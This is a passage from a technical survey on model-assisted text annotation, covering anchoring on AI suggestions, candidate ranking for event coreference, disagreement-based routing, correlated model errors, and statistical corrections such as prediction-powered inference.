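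The suggestions didn't save time. Workers spent 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may account for some of the difference. Workers felt more confident when they had the suggestions.

Without suggestions, the majority of workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87%. GPT-4's average F1 against the human labels therefore rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers had not changed. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen its suggestions. This effect would have changed the findings of a study based on these labels. Unaided workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while those who had seen GPT-4's labels applied it to 19.

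Some of the added labels may have been right, since people can easily overlook one label out of 20. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring speakers' characteristics from what they say, found that annotators doing large batches were usually right when they applied a label but often missed about half the cases, some of which a model found. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent experts to judge which labels were correct, so their experiment shows that suggestions changed the labels but not that suggestions made them worse. The jump in F1 is misleading either way, because it measures the model's agreement with people who had just read its answers.

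### Which errors people catch

People appear to be good at correcting a draft that is plainly wrong, as when they repaired Shalmaneser's poor output and found the squirrels. They are more likely to accept a suggestion that is plausible, or that is wrong only because of a rule in the codebook.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could control the errors. They counted accepted wrong values (undercorrection) separately from rejected correct values (overcorrection).

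Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a task rule, although the rules were on the screen. Many of the errors in the terrorism database broke rules in this way, such as labelling an assassination with a bomb as a bombing. Trained staff would probably catch more of them than these crowdworkers did. Every worker saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the same mistakes people would have made without them.

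Workers who had expressed more scepticism about AI in an earlier survey accepted fewer wrong values. They also rejected more correct ones, but were more accurate overall.

Suggestions can also affect one part of an annotation more than another. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) had 18 volunteers mark events in surveillance videos, with drafts from a system based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The task resembles span annotation because people decide where an event begins and ends and then label it. The drafts made the volunteers 23% faster and raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.62 to 0.67.

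Gutiérrez and colleagues found that people who saw drafts agreed more closely on when events began and ended, but the variety of labels they used hardly changed. The annotators also reversed the draft's judgement of whether an event was normal or abnormal 32% of the time. This suggests that the extra agreement came mostly from removing arbitrary differences in timing, which is harmless. With only 30 videos, the researchers could not rule out a weaker influence on the labels.

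### Safeguards

Several precautions have done little. Schroeder's workers followed the suggestions just as readily when a note said they came from AI. In Beck's experiment, neither a bonus for the most accurate workers nor three wrong suggestions at the start, meant to make people wary, had a clear effect. Zouhar's translators, however, kept fewer of GPT-4's marks after seeing an inserted mistake, 73% in the next document compared with 84% in the document just before the mistake.

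People make fewer corrections when each one takes more work. Beck and colleagues required half of the workers to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers accepted more of the wrong suggestions but also more of the right ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. In structured annotation, correcting often takes far more effort than accepting. Moving one mention to another cluster may mean checking every other mention in both clusters, while accepting the draft takes one click.

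Berzak's reviewers had to remove a symbol beside each word to approve its annotation, which was meant to stop them from accepting the draft without checking it. The draft still anchored them, but the experiment had no group without the symbol, so the symbol may have reduced the anchoring somewhat.

Two other safeguards change what people see. The *WhoSaidIt* annotators gave their own answer before seeing the model's, which keeps the first answer independent but loses most of the time savings because people still do the whole task. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), on historical documents, shows reviewers two conflicting machine outputs, so there is no single suggestion to accept. Reviewers may still overlook a third answer that neither model gave.

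Inserting hidden errors, as Zouhar's team did, is a practical way to check whether people are still reading. The errors should include plausible mistakes and violations of the codebook, since people catch absurd ones anyway. To report its model's accuracy, a project also needs some texts that people annotated from scratch. In Schroeder's experiment, those texts were the only way to discover that GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 and not 0.79.

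## Methods for dividing the work between models and people

People who correct a full machine draft still have to read every text, which limits how much time they can save. A project can save more time by having people review only part of the material, but mistakes in the rest may go unnoticed. Which mistakes are missed depends on how that part is chosen.

### Ranking candidates for the annotator

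In event coreference, a new mention could refer to any event the annotator has already recorded, though most of those possibilities are wrong. Ahmed and colleagues have a program put the likely ones first. Their procedure starts from texts in which someone has already marked the event mentions, and keeps a store of the clusters found so far. For each new mention, it works as follows:

1. Retrieve the existing clusters from the store.
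2. Score each cluster by how similar its mentions are, on average, to the new mention, and rank the clusters.
3. Discard all but the top k.
4. Show these to the annotator one at a time, stopping at the first match.
5. Add the mention to the matching cluster, or start a new cluster if nothing matches, and update the store.

Recall here is the share of cases where the program's suggested clusters include the true match. The comparison count is the number of clusters the annotator looks at for each mention, summed over all mentions. If the match is second on the list, the annotator makes two comparisons for that mention, however long the list is.

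An invented example shows the trade-off in choosing k. Ten new mentions arrive when the store holds more than 20 clusters. Six refer to events already in the store. The program ranks the right cluster first for three of them, and second, third and seventh for the other three. The remaining four mentions refer to new events, so the annotator looks at all k clusters and finds no match.

| k | Comparisons | Matches found, out of 6 | Recall |
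|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | 23 | 5 | 83% |
| 7 | 43 | 6 | 100% |
| 20 | 95 | 6 | 100% |

Raising k from 3 to 7 adds 20 comparisons and finds one more match. Sixteen of the 20 are for the four new events, which have no earlier mention to match. New events are common in real data too. In the ECB+ test set, 45% of the mentions are the first of their event.

Ahmed and colleagues tried three ways of ranking candidates on the test sets of ECB+ and the Gun Violence Corpus, with k from 2 to 20. The first used CDLM, which was later used to select the event pairs for the comparison of GPT-4 with trained annotators. The second used BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word embeddings. The third counted shared words after reducing each word to its dictionary form. All three needed far fewer comparisons than showing candidates in random order.

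To reach 95% recall on ECB+, CDLM needed about half as many comparisons as BERTScore. On the Gun Violence Corpus, the two were close, and both needed roughly three quarters as many comparisons as word overlap. CDLM probably did better on ECB+ because it had already been trained on similar data, which a new project would not have. BERTScore took about seven seconds per test set, while CDLM took around forty minutes for both sets.

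The best result was 97% recall with much less work than full manual annotation. But the annotator in these experiments was a program that looked up the reference labels, so it never overlooked a match or accepted a false one. In the comparison with GPT-4, trained annotators recognised only 83% of the coreferent pairs they were shown. At that rate, they would find about 81% of all matches using a ranking with 97% recall. A person who sees a whole cluster may do better than one who sees a single pair. But each human error also changes the stored clusters, so later mentions are compared with faulty ones.

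### Links that nobody sees

A word-overlap ranking tends to lose links between mentions that use different words, as the Doctor Who mentions show. Suppose the store holds the clusters {m2} (*replacing*) and {m3, m4} (*takes over*, *stepped into*), and the new mention is m1 (*replace*). The ranking gives a weight of 0.7 to the mentions themselves and 0.3 to their sentences. The wrong cluster, {m2}, scores at least 0.7 because it has the same verb, while the right one can score at most 0.3. An annotator shown only the top-ranked cluster (k = 1) correctly rejects {m2} and starts a new cluster instead of linking m1 to {m3, m4}.

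In the resulting record, m1 looks the same as a mention of a new event. A single discarded candidate can also start a split that grows, because later mentions of the same event may match either cluster. Since the annotator stops at the first match, the procedure never merges the two clusters. If an event with ten mentions ends up as two clusters of five, 25 of its 45 coreferent pairs are missing.

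Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the finished dataset may be biased towards the ranking model, especially when k is small. Links between differently worded mentions are the most likely to be left out. A system that relies on wording would score too well, because the cases it gets wrong are missing from the reference labels.

Ranking can also influence people directly. *X-AMR Annotation Tool* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a later tool from the same group, which ranks event arguments that annotators have entered before and selects the top one by default. Two linguistics students used it to add participants, places and times to ECB+. They kept its choice of verb sense more than 80% of the time, but one accepted more of its suggested arguments than the other. Anchoring on the preselected answer may explain some of these acceptances. On a sample of 120 mentions, GPT did well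 on places and times but poorly on verb senses and participants. The weakness on participants is serious for coreference, because participants distinguish the two changes of actor in Doctor Who.

### A coreference dataset built with ranking

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, had human annotators judge ranked pairs of events to build the Richer EventCorefBank. It contains 544 news articles on four topics, including Vladimir Putin's 2024 election win and Kyle Rittenhouse's acquittal. After a program marked the events, OpenAI's o1-preview processed each article and rewrote its sentences to include missing participants, places and times, so that annotators could judge a pair of sentences without opening the articles. Other programs then paired events of the same broad type in similar articles from one news source and ranked the pairs. Annotators worked down the list and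 stopped after 200 consecutive non-coreferent pairs.

The four annotators were researchers and graduate students who worked in teams of two. After practising on 200 pairs, both members of a team labelled the same 400 pairs for each news source. Cohen's kappa was 0.70 on the full set of relations and 0.78 on whether two mentions corefer. The 2023 experiment with GPT-4 used much the same relations, and its trained annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. The four annotators' longer practice probably raised their agreement, but the texts and pairs also differed.

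One person labelled each of the remaining pairs. A pair took 15 seconds on average, and the whole job took 254 hours for 13,384 mentions, or a little over a minute per mention. (The paper gives a total of 51,665 pairs, but the rows of its table add up to 56,165.)

Zhao and colleagues conclude that rewriting made annotation faster without harming quality. The speed is impressive, but nobody annotated the same pairs from the original articles, so there is no direct measure of whether rewriting saved time. There is better evidence that rewriting was useful, since 39 of 100 sampled pairs would have received the wrong answer "Cannot-Decide" without the added details.

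It is unknown how often o1-preview added false details. Kappa would not reveal these errors, because both annotators read the same rewritten sentence and a wrong date would mislead them both. Indirect evidence suggests that the labels were not full of mistakes. Models trained on three of the four topics scored between 78.8 and 82.9 on the ECB+ test set, compared with 82.9 for a model trained on ECB+ itself.

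That check is less informative about missing links, which depend on the stopping rule. If one in a hundred of the next pairs were coreferent, a run of 200 without a match would still happen 13% of the time. People saw 12,796 of the roughly 2.2 million pairs of mentions from one news source on Putin's election. Nearly all of the other pairs must be unrelated, but if even one in 10,000 were coreferent, about 220 links would be missing.

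Missing a pair does less harm here than discarding a candidate in the earlier procedure. The clusters come from all the links together, so an annotator who has linked m1 to m3 and m3 to m4 doesn't need to see m1 and m4 together. An event splits in two only if every link between its parts is missing.

### Sending uncertain texts to people

For tasks with one label per text, a project can choose which texts people see instead of which links. The simplest approach is to let the model label the texts it seems sure about. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, measured this by asking GPT-3.5-turbo each question in seven forms, including multiple choice, true or false, and a leading question ("I think the following two sentences are paraphrases. Do you agree?"). They then calculated the entropy of the answers:

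entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers that give a particular label, and the sum runs over the labels. Seven identical answers have an entropy of 0, a split of six to one gives 0.41, and a split of four to three gives 0.68. The model's majority answer becomes the label for the texts with the lowest entropy, and people label the rest.

Li and colleagues compared the resulting datasets by training the same small classifier on each mixture of labels and testing it on human-labelled texts. The table gives the classifier's F1 as a percentage.

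| Task | People only | 40% from the model, chosen at random | 40% from the model, chosen by entropy | Model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 88.2 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 82.6 |
| Types of question | 92.1 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 75.8 |
| Stance of tweets on abortion | 60.2 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Changes in word meaning | 57.5 | 53.2 | 56.9 | 42.0 |
| Paraphrases | 83.4 | 74.4 | 79.8 | 65.9 |
| Conversations that turn hostile | 71.3 | 54.5 | 64.2 | 54.1 |

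Using entropy to choose which items the model labels worked better than choosing at random on all six tasks, and the difference was significant on the last three. For news topics, the model could label more than 40% of the items without lowering the score. For stance and hostile conversations, giving the model any of the labeling lowered the score.

Asking the model to rate its confidence worked less well than using seven different prompts. On news topics, 94% of its confidence scores were 0.8 or higher, so they hardly separated good labels from bad ones. On paraphrases, the labels it was more confident about matched the human labels less often. Repeating one prompt seven times also worked less well, because the model usually gave the same answer each time.

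GPT-3.5-turbo is long out of date, so a current model could probably take over a larger share of the work. Li and colleagues used the datasets' existing labels in place of new human annotation and treated them as correct. In a real project, people would receive the hardest texts and label them less reliably than average, so a budget based on the average time and accuracy per text would be too optimistic.

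### Using disagreement to improve the codebook

Nakamura and colleagues found that their models disagreed mostly on texts that also divided people. They recommend instead using the difficult cases to revise the codebook. People first label a small random sample and revise the codebook where it fails. Several models then apply the revised codebook to more texts, and people read those on which the models differ. People keep revising the codebook until clearer rules no longer settle the disagreements, and only then have the models label the full collection. Models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other should be left out, since they may disagree only because they can't follow the instructions.

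A new rule can settle the labels of many texts at once, while correcting a label settles only one. The random sample is also useful because it includes texts that the models agree on, which people would miss if they read only the disputed ones. Nakamura and colleagues did not test how much human work the procedure saves or how many errors it leaves.

Two other studies use disagreement in similar ways. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) calculates it for each label in the codebook as well as for each text, and spreads the experts' effort over labels with high, medium and low disagreement. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), four models label comments that the public sent to government, then see each other's labels and reconsider. People then concentrate on the comments that the models still label differently.

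Having people settle only the disagreements takes even less human work. For *Peerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 800 claims from peer reviews, and a person decided between them wherever they differed. GPT-5-mini was right in about 49% of these disagreements and Claude in about 41%. In the remaining tenth both were wrong, and the person supplied a third label. No person reviewed the claims on which the models agreed, so any mistake they shared went unnoticed.

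### Errors that models share

How many errors disagreement can reveal depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that accept or reject false claims. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

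Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong on 0.5% of the claims if their errors were independent, so their disagreements would reveal 90% of the better model's errors. If the weaker model made all of the better one's errors as well as its own, both would be wrong on 5% of the claims, and their disagreements would reveal none of the better model's errors. Tests on 15 open models found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their answers. At that correlation, both models would be wrong on about 2.1% of the claims, and their disagreements would reveal 57% of the better model's errors.

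Adding more models helps less than it would if they were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models acting as judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The overlap was greater among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but comparing them may reveal a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

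Using one model with several prompts has the same weakness. If the model misreads every sarcastic text the same way under every prompt, its answers on those texts have zero entropy, so none of those texts is sent to a person. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, sampled 50 answers to each question in a set of exam questions and found only a weak to moderate link between a model's agreement with itself and its accuracy. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models, which was overconfident.

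High agreement among models does not prove that their labels are good. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' difficulties from 100 pieces of tutoring dialogue. Their kappas were 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, since the two raters had agreed only moderately before discussion, but random human mistakes would not explain why the models leaned towards the same wrong categories.

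Agreement between models is less reliable when they all find nothing. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems searched companies' annual reports for numerical limits in their loan agreements. Other models then read a sample of the reports in full. These models confirmed the limit in 138 of the 140 cases where all four systems had reported one, but they also found a limit in 16 of the 220 cases where all four had reported none. The errors came from steps the four systems shared, such as the selection of passages and the kinds of clause listed in the prompt. Swapping one model for another would not have helped, because none of them would have received the right passage.

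Span and coreference annotation can have the same problem. If no model marks a mention, there is no disagreement about it, so it isn't sent to a person.

### Logical rules and a stronger model

Some projects send difficult cases to a better model instead of a person. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system, in use at an online retailer, that divides items between a direct answer, a slower answer with reasoning, and human review. *From Single- to Cross-Document*, a benchmark from July 2026, takes its event labels from models and uses no people in the labelling.

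DeepSeek-V3.2 first marks the events and compares its answers with examples of six common errors identified in a pilot study, such as marking a plan as something that has happened. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max then label the relations within each document, following logical rules, for example that two mentions of the same event can't be cause and effect. A label stands only if all three models agree, although the paper calls this majority voting. Otherwise, a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.5 decides.

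For events in different documents, the program considers only pairs that are similar in meaning, share participants and come from articles published within a month of each other. It then copies relations, such as one event causing another, across coreference links.

People checked the results at three points. In a sample of 200, 87% of the marked events were correct. In a sample of 100, 82% of the relations were correct, with a margin of error of about 7 points. People also reviewed all 3,290 questions in the finished benchmark to confirm the answers and remove ambiguous options.

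The last check makes the benchmark more trustworthy than the event data it is built on. The developers have also released the labelling program, and its users will get the unreviewed labels. If a coreference link and a causal relation are each right 82% of the time, independently of each other, both are right only 67% of the time when the program combines them. The two sample checks measured whether the labels were correct, so they don't measure how many events and relations the models missed.

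To make the benchmark harder, the developers favoured event pairs that models such as GPT-4o had at first got wrong. Some of those pairs are hard, but others may be mislabelled, so this choice probably increased the share of bad labels that the final reviewers had to find. The paper does not report how many they corrected. Claude Opus 4.5 was also among the models tested, and it did best on many of the tasks. Some of its lead could come from labels that it had settled itself and that reviewers then accepted.

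Logical rules are useful but catch only some of the errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. Checking for such contradictions caught between 30 and 78% of the shared errors. In the rest, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent. A false coreference link can also satisfy every logical rule.

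### Testing a model on human work, then extending it

A project can also compare a model with human annotators on part of the data and, if the model does well enough, have it label the rest. *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) did this with British car advertisements. Annotators had to mark each phrase that names a feature, such as "heated seats", and link it to the right entries in a catalogue of about 150 features for the exact car advertised.

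Gemini models drafted the phrases. More than 40 university students corrected the drafts, then linked some of the phrases to matching catalogue entries, choosing from lists of about 16 options. A newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, repeated the linking on 1,301 of these records with the same lists.

| | Exactly the same links | Cohen's kappa | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 52.5% | 0.641 | 0.549–0.725 |
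| A person and the model | 67.2% | 0.682 | 0.653–0.708 |

The two rows come from different samples. Only 108 tasks had labels from two people, and if these were harder than the rest, the human figure is too low. Ventirozos and colleagues therefore claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional human annotator. They also developed the prompt on the same 1,301 records, which could make the model's figure too high. That effect was probably small, since kappa was 0.687 when the model labelled all 5,440 records that people had labelled.

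The model's answers matched people's much more often on simple records than on complex ones. It gave exactly the same answer as the person 82% of the time when the person had chosen no links, 74% with one link, 34% with two or three, and 14% with four or more. Exact agreement is naturally harder with more links, and an audit found that many of these disagreements were human mistakes. Even so, a project whose records mostly have several links could not rely on the overall kappa of 0.682.

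The model then linked another 9,627 phrases that people had marked but not linked. This was harder because the lists had 93 options on average instead of 16. The agreement figures come from the short lists and may not hold for the long ones.

A program removed any link to a feature that was not on the list, which happened only three times in 10,928 records. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra then judged 1,445 of the remaining links and rejected 1.5% and 2.3% of them, respectively. Both rates are low, but models may miss some of the same errors. Nobody checked for missing links, which may be the bigger problem, since the model's recall against the human labels (64%) was lower than its precision (77%).

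Ventirozos and colleagues also ran a check that other projects could copy. They trained a small model only on machine-made labels, and its F1 was 55% on advertisements that people had labelled, compared with 68% on advertisements with machine-made labels. The gap doesn't measure the machine's errors exactly, because the advertisements differed and some of the human labels were wrong. But a project that tested only on machine-made labels would have reported the higher figure.

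### Sampling the part that people skipped

The surest way to find hidden errors is to have people label a random sample of the items they would otherwise skip, without seeing the model's labels. This is straightforward when each text gets a single label. If people find no errors in 300 randomly chosen texts on which the models agree, the error rate among all such texts is very likely below 1%.

Coreference needs a different kind of sample because true links are rare among the discarded pairs. If one discarded pair in a thousand is coreferent, a random sample of 500 pairs will contain no links about 61% of the time, even though a million discarded pairs would contain a thousand. Sampling mentions makes more sense. An annotator could take 100 mentions that started a new cluster and search the whole topic for earlier mentions of the same events, without a ranking to guide the search. This is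 slow, but it gives a direct estimate of how often the program discarded the right answer.

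## Statistical correction of results based on model labels

Researchers can use a random sample of human labels to estimate how many errors a model makes. They can also use it to correct a result based on the model's labels, such as the share of articles that criticise the government, without correcting each label.

### How accurate labels lead to false findings

Suppose a model labels 5,000 articles from each of two newspapers, and 25% of the articles in each paper criticise the government. The model labels the second paper perfectly but wrongly labels 4% of the first paper's articles as critical, perhaps because that paper quotes the opposition more often. It is right on 98% of all the articles, but it labels 29% of the first paper's articles as critical and 25% of the second's. The standard error of this difference, which measures how much the estimate varies by chance from sample to sample,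 is about 0.9 points, so the 4-point gap would count as highly significant.

Labeling more articles makes the problem worse. With 500 articles per paper, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the researcher would see no clear difference. With 5,000, the random error shrinks but the systematic error does not, so the false difference looks certain.

GPT-4o's labels led to a mistake of this kind with real data. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) studied whether headlines with words such as "expert" and "proven" were more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern. They were less likely to according to the human labels, but more likely to according to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o agreed with people more on this task (kappa 0.57) than on the other two tasks in the study.

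Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, contained it in only 40%.

### Wrong conclusions in 37 tasks

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion because of their choice of model, prompt or settings. They call this "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intends it. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 published social science studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with the models' labels.

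| Labels from | Wrong conclusions overall | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random guessing | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. All the models are now old, and larger models made fewer errors, so current ones may do better. But on one task, some model labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The F1 here weights each class by how common it is, so a high score can hide poor results on a rare class. High agreement between human annotators did not predict fewer wrong conclusions, and a model that passed the alternative annotator test could still produce them.

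Some of these errors would probably occur with human annotators too. Wrong conclusions were most common when the result was close to the significance threshold, where changing a few labels can reverse the conclusion. Baumann and colleagues compared the models with random guessing but not with a second set of human labels, so it is unclear how often another team of people would have reached a different conclusion. On the other hand, they removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier for the models.

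A dishonest researcher could do much more damage by choosing among the models and prompts in the study. They could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and reverse 68% of the real differences. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers publish their prompts and analysis in advance, then run them on the next suitable model released. In two tasks with no real effect, about 73% of the setups that produced a false result on one model did not do so on the next. This makes cherry-picking harder, but it would not remove a bias that successive models share.

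### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many model labels with a few human ones. For an average or a percentage, the formula is:

corrected estimate = model's average on the large set + average of (human label − model label) in the human-labelled sample

If the sample is random, the model's average in the sample differs from its average in the large set only by chance. The two model averages therefore cancel in expectation, leaving the average of the human labels. This holds however biased the model is. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

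In a hypothetical example, a model labels 10,000 texts and marks 30% of them positive. People and the model then label another 500 texts drawn at random from the same collection.

| | People: positive | People: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: positive | 105 | 50 | 155 |
| Model: negative | 25 | 320 | 345 |
| Total | 130 | 370 | 500 |

The model marks 31% of the sample positive and people mark 26%. False positives make up 10% of the sample and false negatives 5%. The model's positive rate is 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 5 = 25%.

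The standard error depends on how much the differences between human and model labels vary. The difference is −1 for 10% of the texts, +1 for 5% and 0 for the rest, so its average is −0.05 and its variance is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The variance of the model's labels on the large set is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This gives:

standard error = √(0.1475/500 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 26% with a standard error of √(0.26 × 0.74/500), or 2.0 points. To reach 1.8 points without the model, people would have to label about 610 texts. The correction removes the bias, but the 10,000 model labels add only as much precision as about 110 more human labels. More model labels would hardly help, since the standard error could not fall below 1.7 points.

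Without any correction, the researcher would have reported 30% with a standard error of 0.5 points, which is both more precise and wrong.

A weaker model can even make the estimate less precise. If the model and people had disagreed on 20% of the texts instead of 15%, with the same bias of 5 points, the corrected estimate would have had a slightly larger standard error than the human labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, prevents this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the best weight for independent texts:

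weight = covariance of human and model labels / ((1 + n/N) × variance of model labels)

Here n is the number of human-labelled texts and N is the number of texts in the large set. In the invented example, the weight is about 0.58. The estimate becomes 25.4% and the standard error falls to 1.5 points, so the model labels now improve precision about as much as 320 additional human labels would. If the model is useless, its weight is near zero and the estimate from the human labels is almost unchanged.

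The researcher has to correct the two newspapers' figures separately. Suppose people label 250 articles from each newspaper and find 10 false positives in the first and no errors in the second. The correction lowers the first newspaper's figure by 4 points, which removes the false difference. A single correction for both would have lowered each figure by 2 points and left the difference unchanged. The standard error of the corrected difference is 1.5 points, compared with 3.9 for the human labels alone. The gain in precision is much larger than in the previous case because this model is nearly always right.

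### Regressions and unequal sampling

Researchers often want to relate labels to several characteristics at once, for example to learn whether a politician's party, chamber and ideology predict the topics of their bills. Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, extends the correction to regressions. It also lets researchers sample some texts more heavily than others, as long as they know each text's chance of selection.

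A program first predicts the human label of each text from the model's label and any other useful information. The method trains the program on one part of the human-labelled texts and applies it to another, so that it never predicts a label it has already seen. Each text then gets a corrected label:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection

Texts that people did not label keep the model's predicted label. Suppose the model predicts 1 for 20 similar texts whose correct label is 0, and people label one of them. Each text had a 0.05 probability of being chosen, so the corrected label of the chosen text is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19. That value is not meaningful for a single text, but the 20 labels add up to 0, which is the correct total. The researcher runs the regression on the corrected labels.

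Every text must have some chance of being selected for human labeling. If people label only the texts on which models disagree, a project can't use those human labels to correct errors in the rest.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. For 17 of them, they estimated how common each category was, using labels from a 2023 model, Flan-UL2, and 100 human labels. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for four of these datasets.

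| Task | Model's accuracy | Error, model labels only | Error, human labels only | Error, corrected | Coverage of 95% intervals, model labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1% |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 67% |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0% |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 17% |

The corrected intervals contained the true value about 94 to 96% of the time. For emotion, the uncorrected estimates were closest to the truth on average, but their intervals were too narrow. Researchers could not have known in advance that the uncorrected estimates would be close to the truth for emotion but very far from it for toxicity. The correction added little precision where the model performed poorly.

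### Choosing which texts people label

Human labels are most useful where the model is likely to be wrong. In the confidence-driven method of Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4o labels each text and then gives a probability that its label is correct. As human labels come in, the method estimates how well this probability predicts errors. Texts with a higher predicted error are more likely to be selected for human labeling, and the estimate corrects for these unequal chances as design-based supervised learning does. The estimate also uses a tuned weight, as in PPI++.

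The table shows how much the model's labels added to 500 human ones. A gain of 30% means the estimate was as precise as one from 650 human labels. The comparison method chose texts at random and gave the model's labels full weight.

| Quantity estimated | Random choice, full weight | Confidence-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging words on politeness | −17% | +30% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | −8% | +319% |
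| Link between "expert" words and stance on warming | +14% | +103% |
| Share of left-leaning news | +21% | +30% |
| Share of right-leaning news | +61% | +64% |

The comparison method used neither targeted sampling nor a tuned weight, so these results don't show how much targeted sampling contributed. In the hypothetical example above, tuning alone nearly tripled the value of the model's labels.

Targeted sampling can also be less precise than random sampling when the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, as GPT-3.5-turbo's sometimes was in Li and colleagues' tests. If a confident answer has only a 2% chance of selection, a mistake that people find there counts 50 times, so a few such mistakes can change the estimate a lot. The estimate is still unbiased in large samples.

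### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels to avoid wrong conclusions. When human and model labels were simply mixed, 30 to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference appeared to show one. With 100 human labels alone, the rate was about 10%. The confidence-driven method reduced it to the intended 5%, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably.

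However, the corrected methods missed more real differences than simple mixing did, by up to 60 percentage points. Most of this gap arises because they account for uncertainty in the model labels, which leaves them with the precision of perhaps a few hundred labels. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of model labels as if they were all correct, so it finds more differences, both real and false.

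With 1,000 human labels alone, about 20% of the conclusions were wrong, and no method that used model labels did better on average. This is surprising because, in theory, a tuned correction should be at least as precise as human labels alone. However, that guarantee holds only for large samples. With few labels and rare categories, errors in estimating the weight and the selection probabilities may cancel out the gain. The models were also weaker than today's, so their labels added less information. Using the human sample to choose the best model for each task lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

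### Texts with more than one defensible label

All these corrections assume the human label is right. For texts with no single correct label, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of one number. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as negative, and the upper end counts them all as positive.

Suppose 20% of texts are clearly positive, 68% clearly negative and 12% ambiguous. The share of positives is then between 20% and 32%. More labels won't narrow this range, but a clearer codebook might.

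So that people don't have to check every text for ambiguity, researchers first use disagreement between models to guess which texts are ambiguous. People then judge a random sample, and researchers use the difference between these judgments and the guesses to correct the total, much as in prediction-powered inference. Nakamura and colleagues advise treating doubtful texts as ambiguous, because this only widens the range, whereas missing ambiguous texts can make it too narrow.

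The ranges quickly become too wide for comparing groups. If a second group has 30% clear positives and also 12% ambiguous texts, its share is between 30% and 42%, and the difference between the groups could be from −2 to 22 points. The basic form of the method also assumes that labels on clear texts are correct, so it doesn't remove the kind of bias in the newspaper example.

### Missed mentions and dependent links

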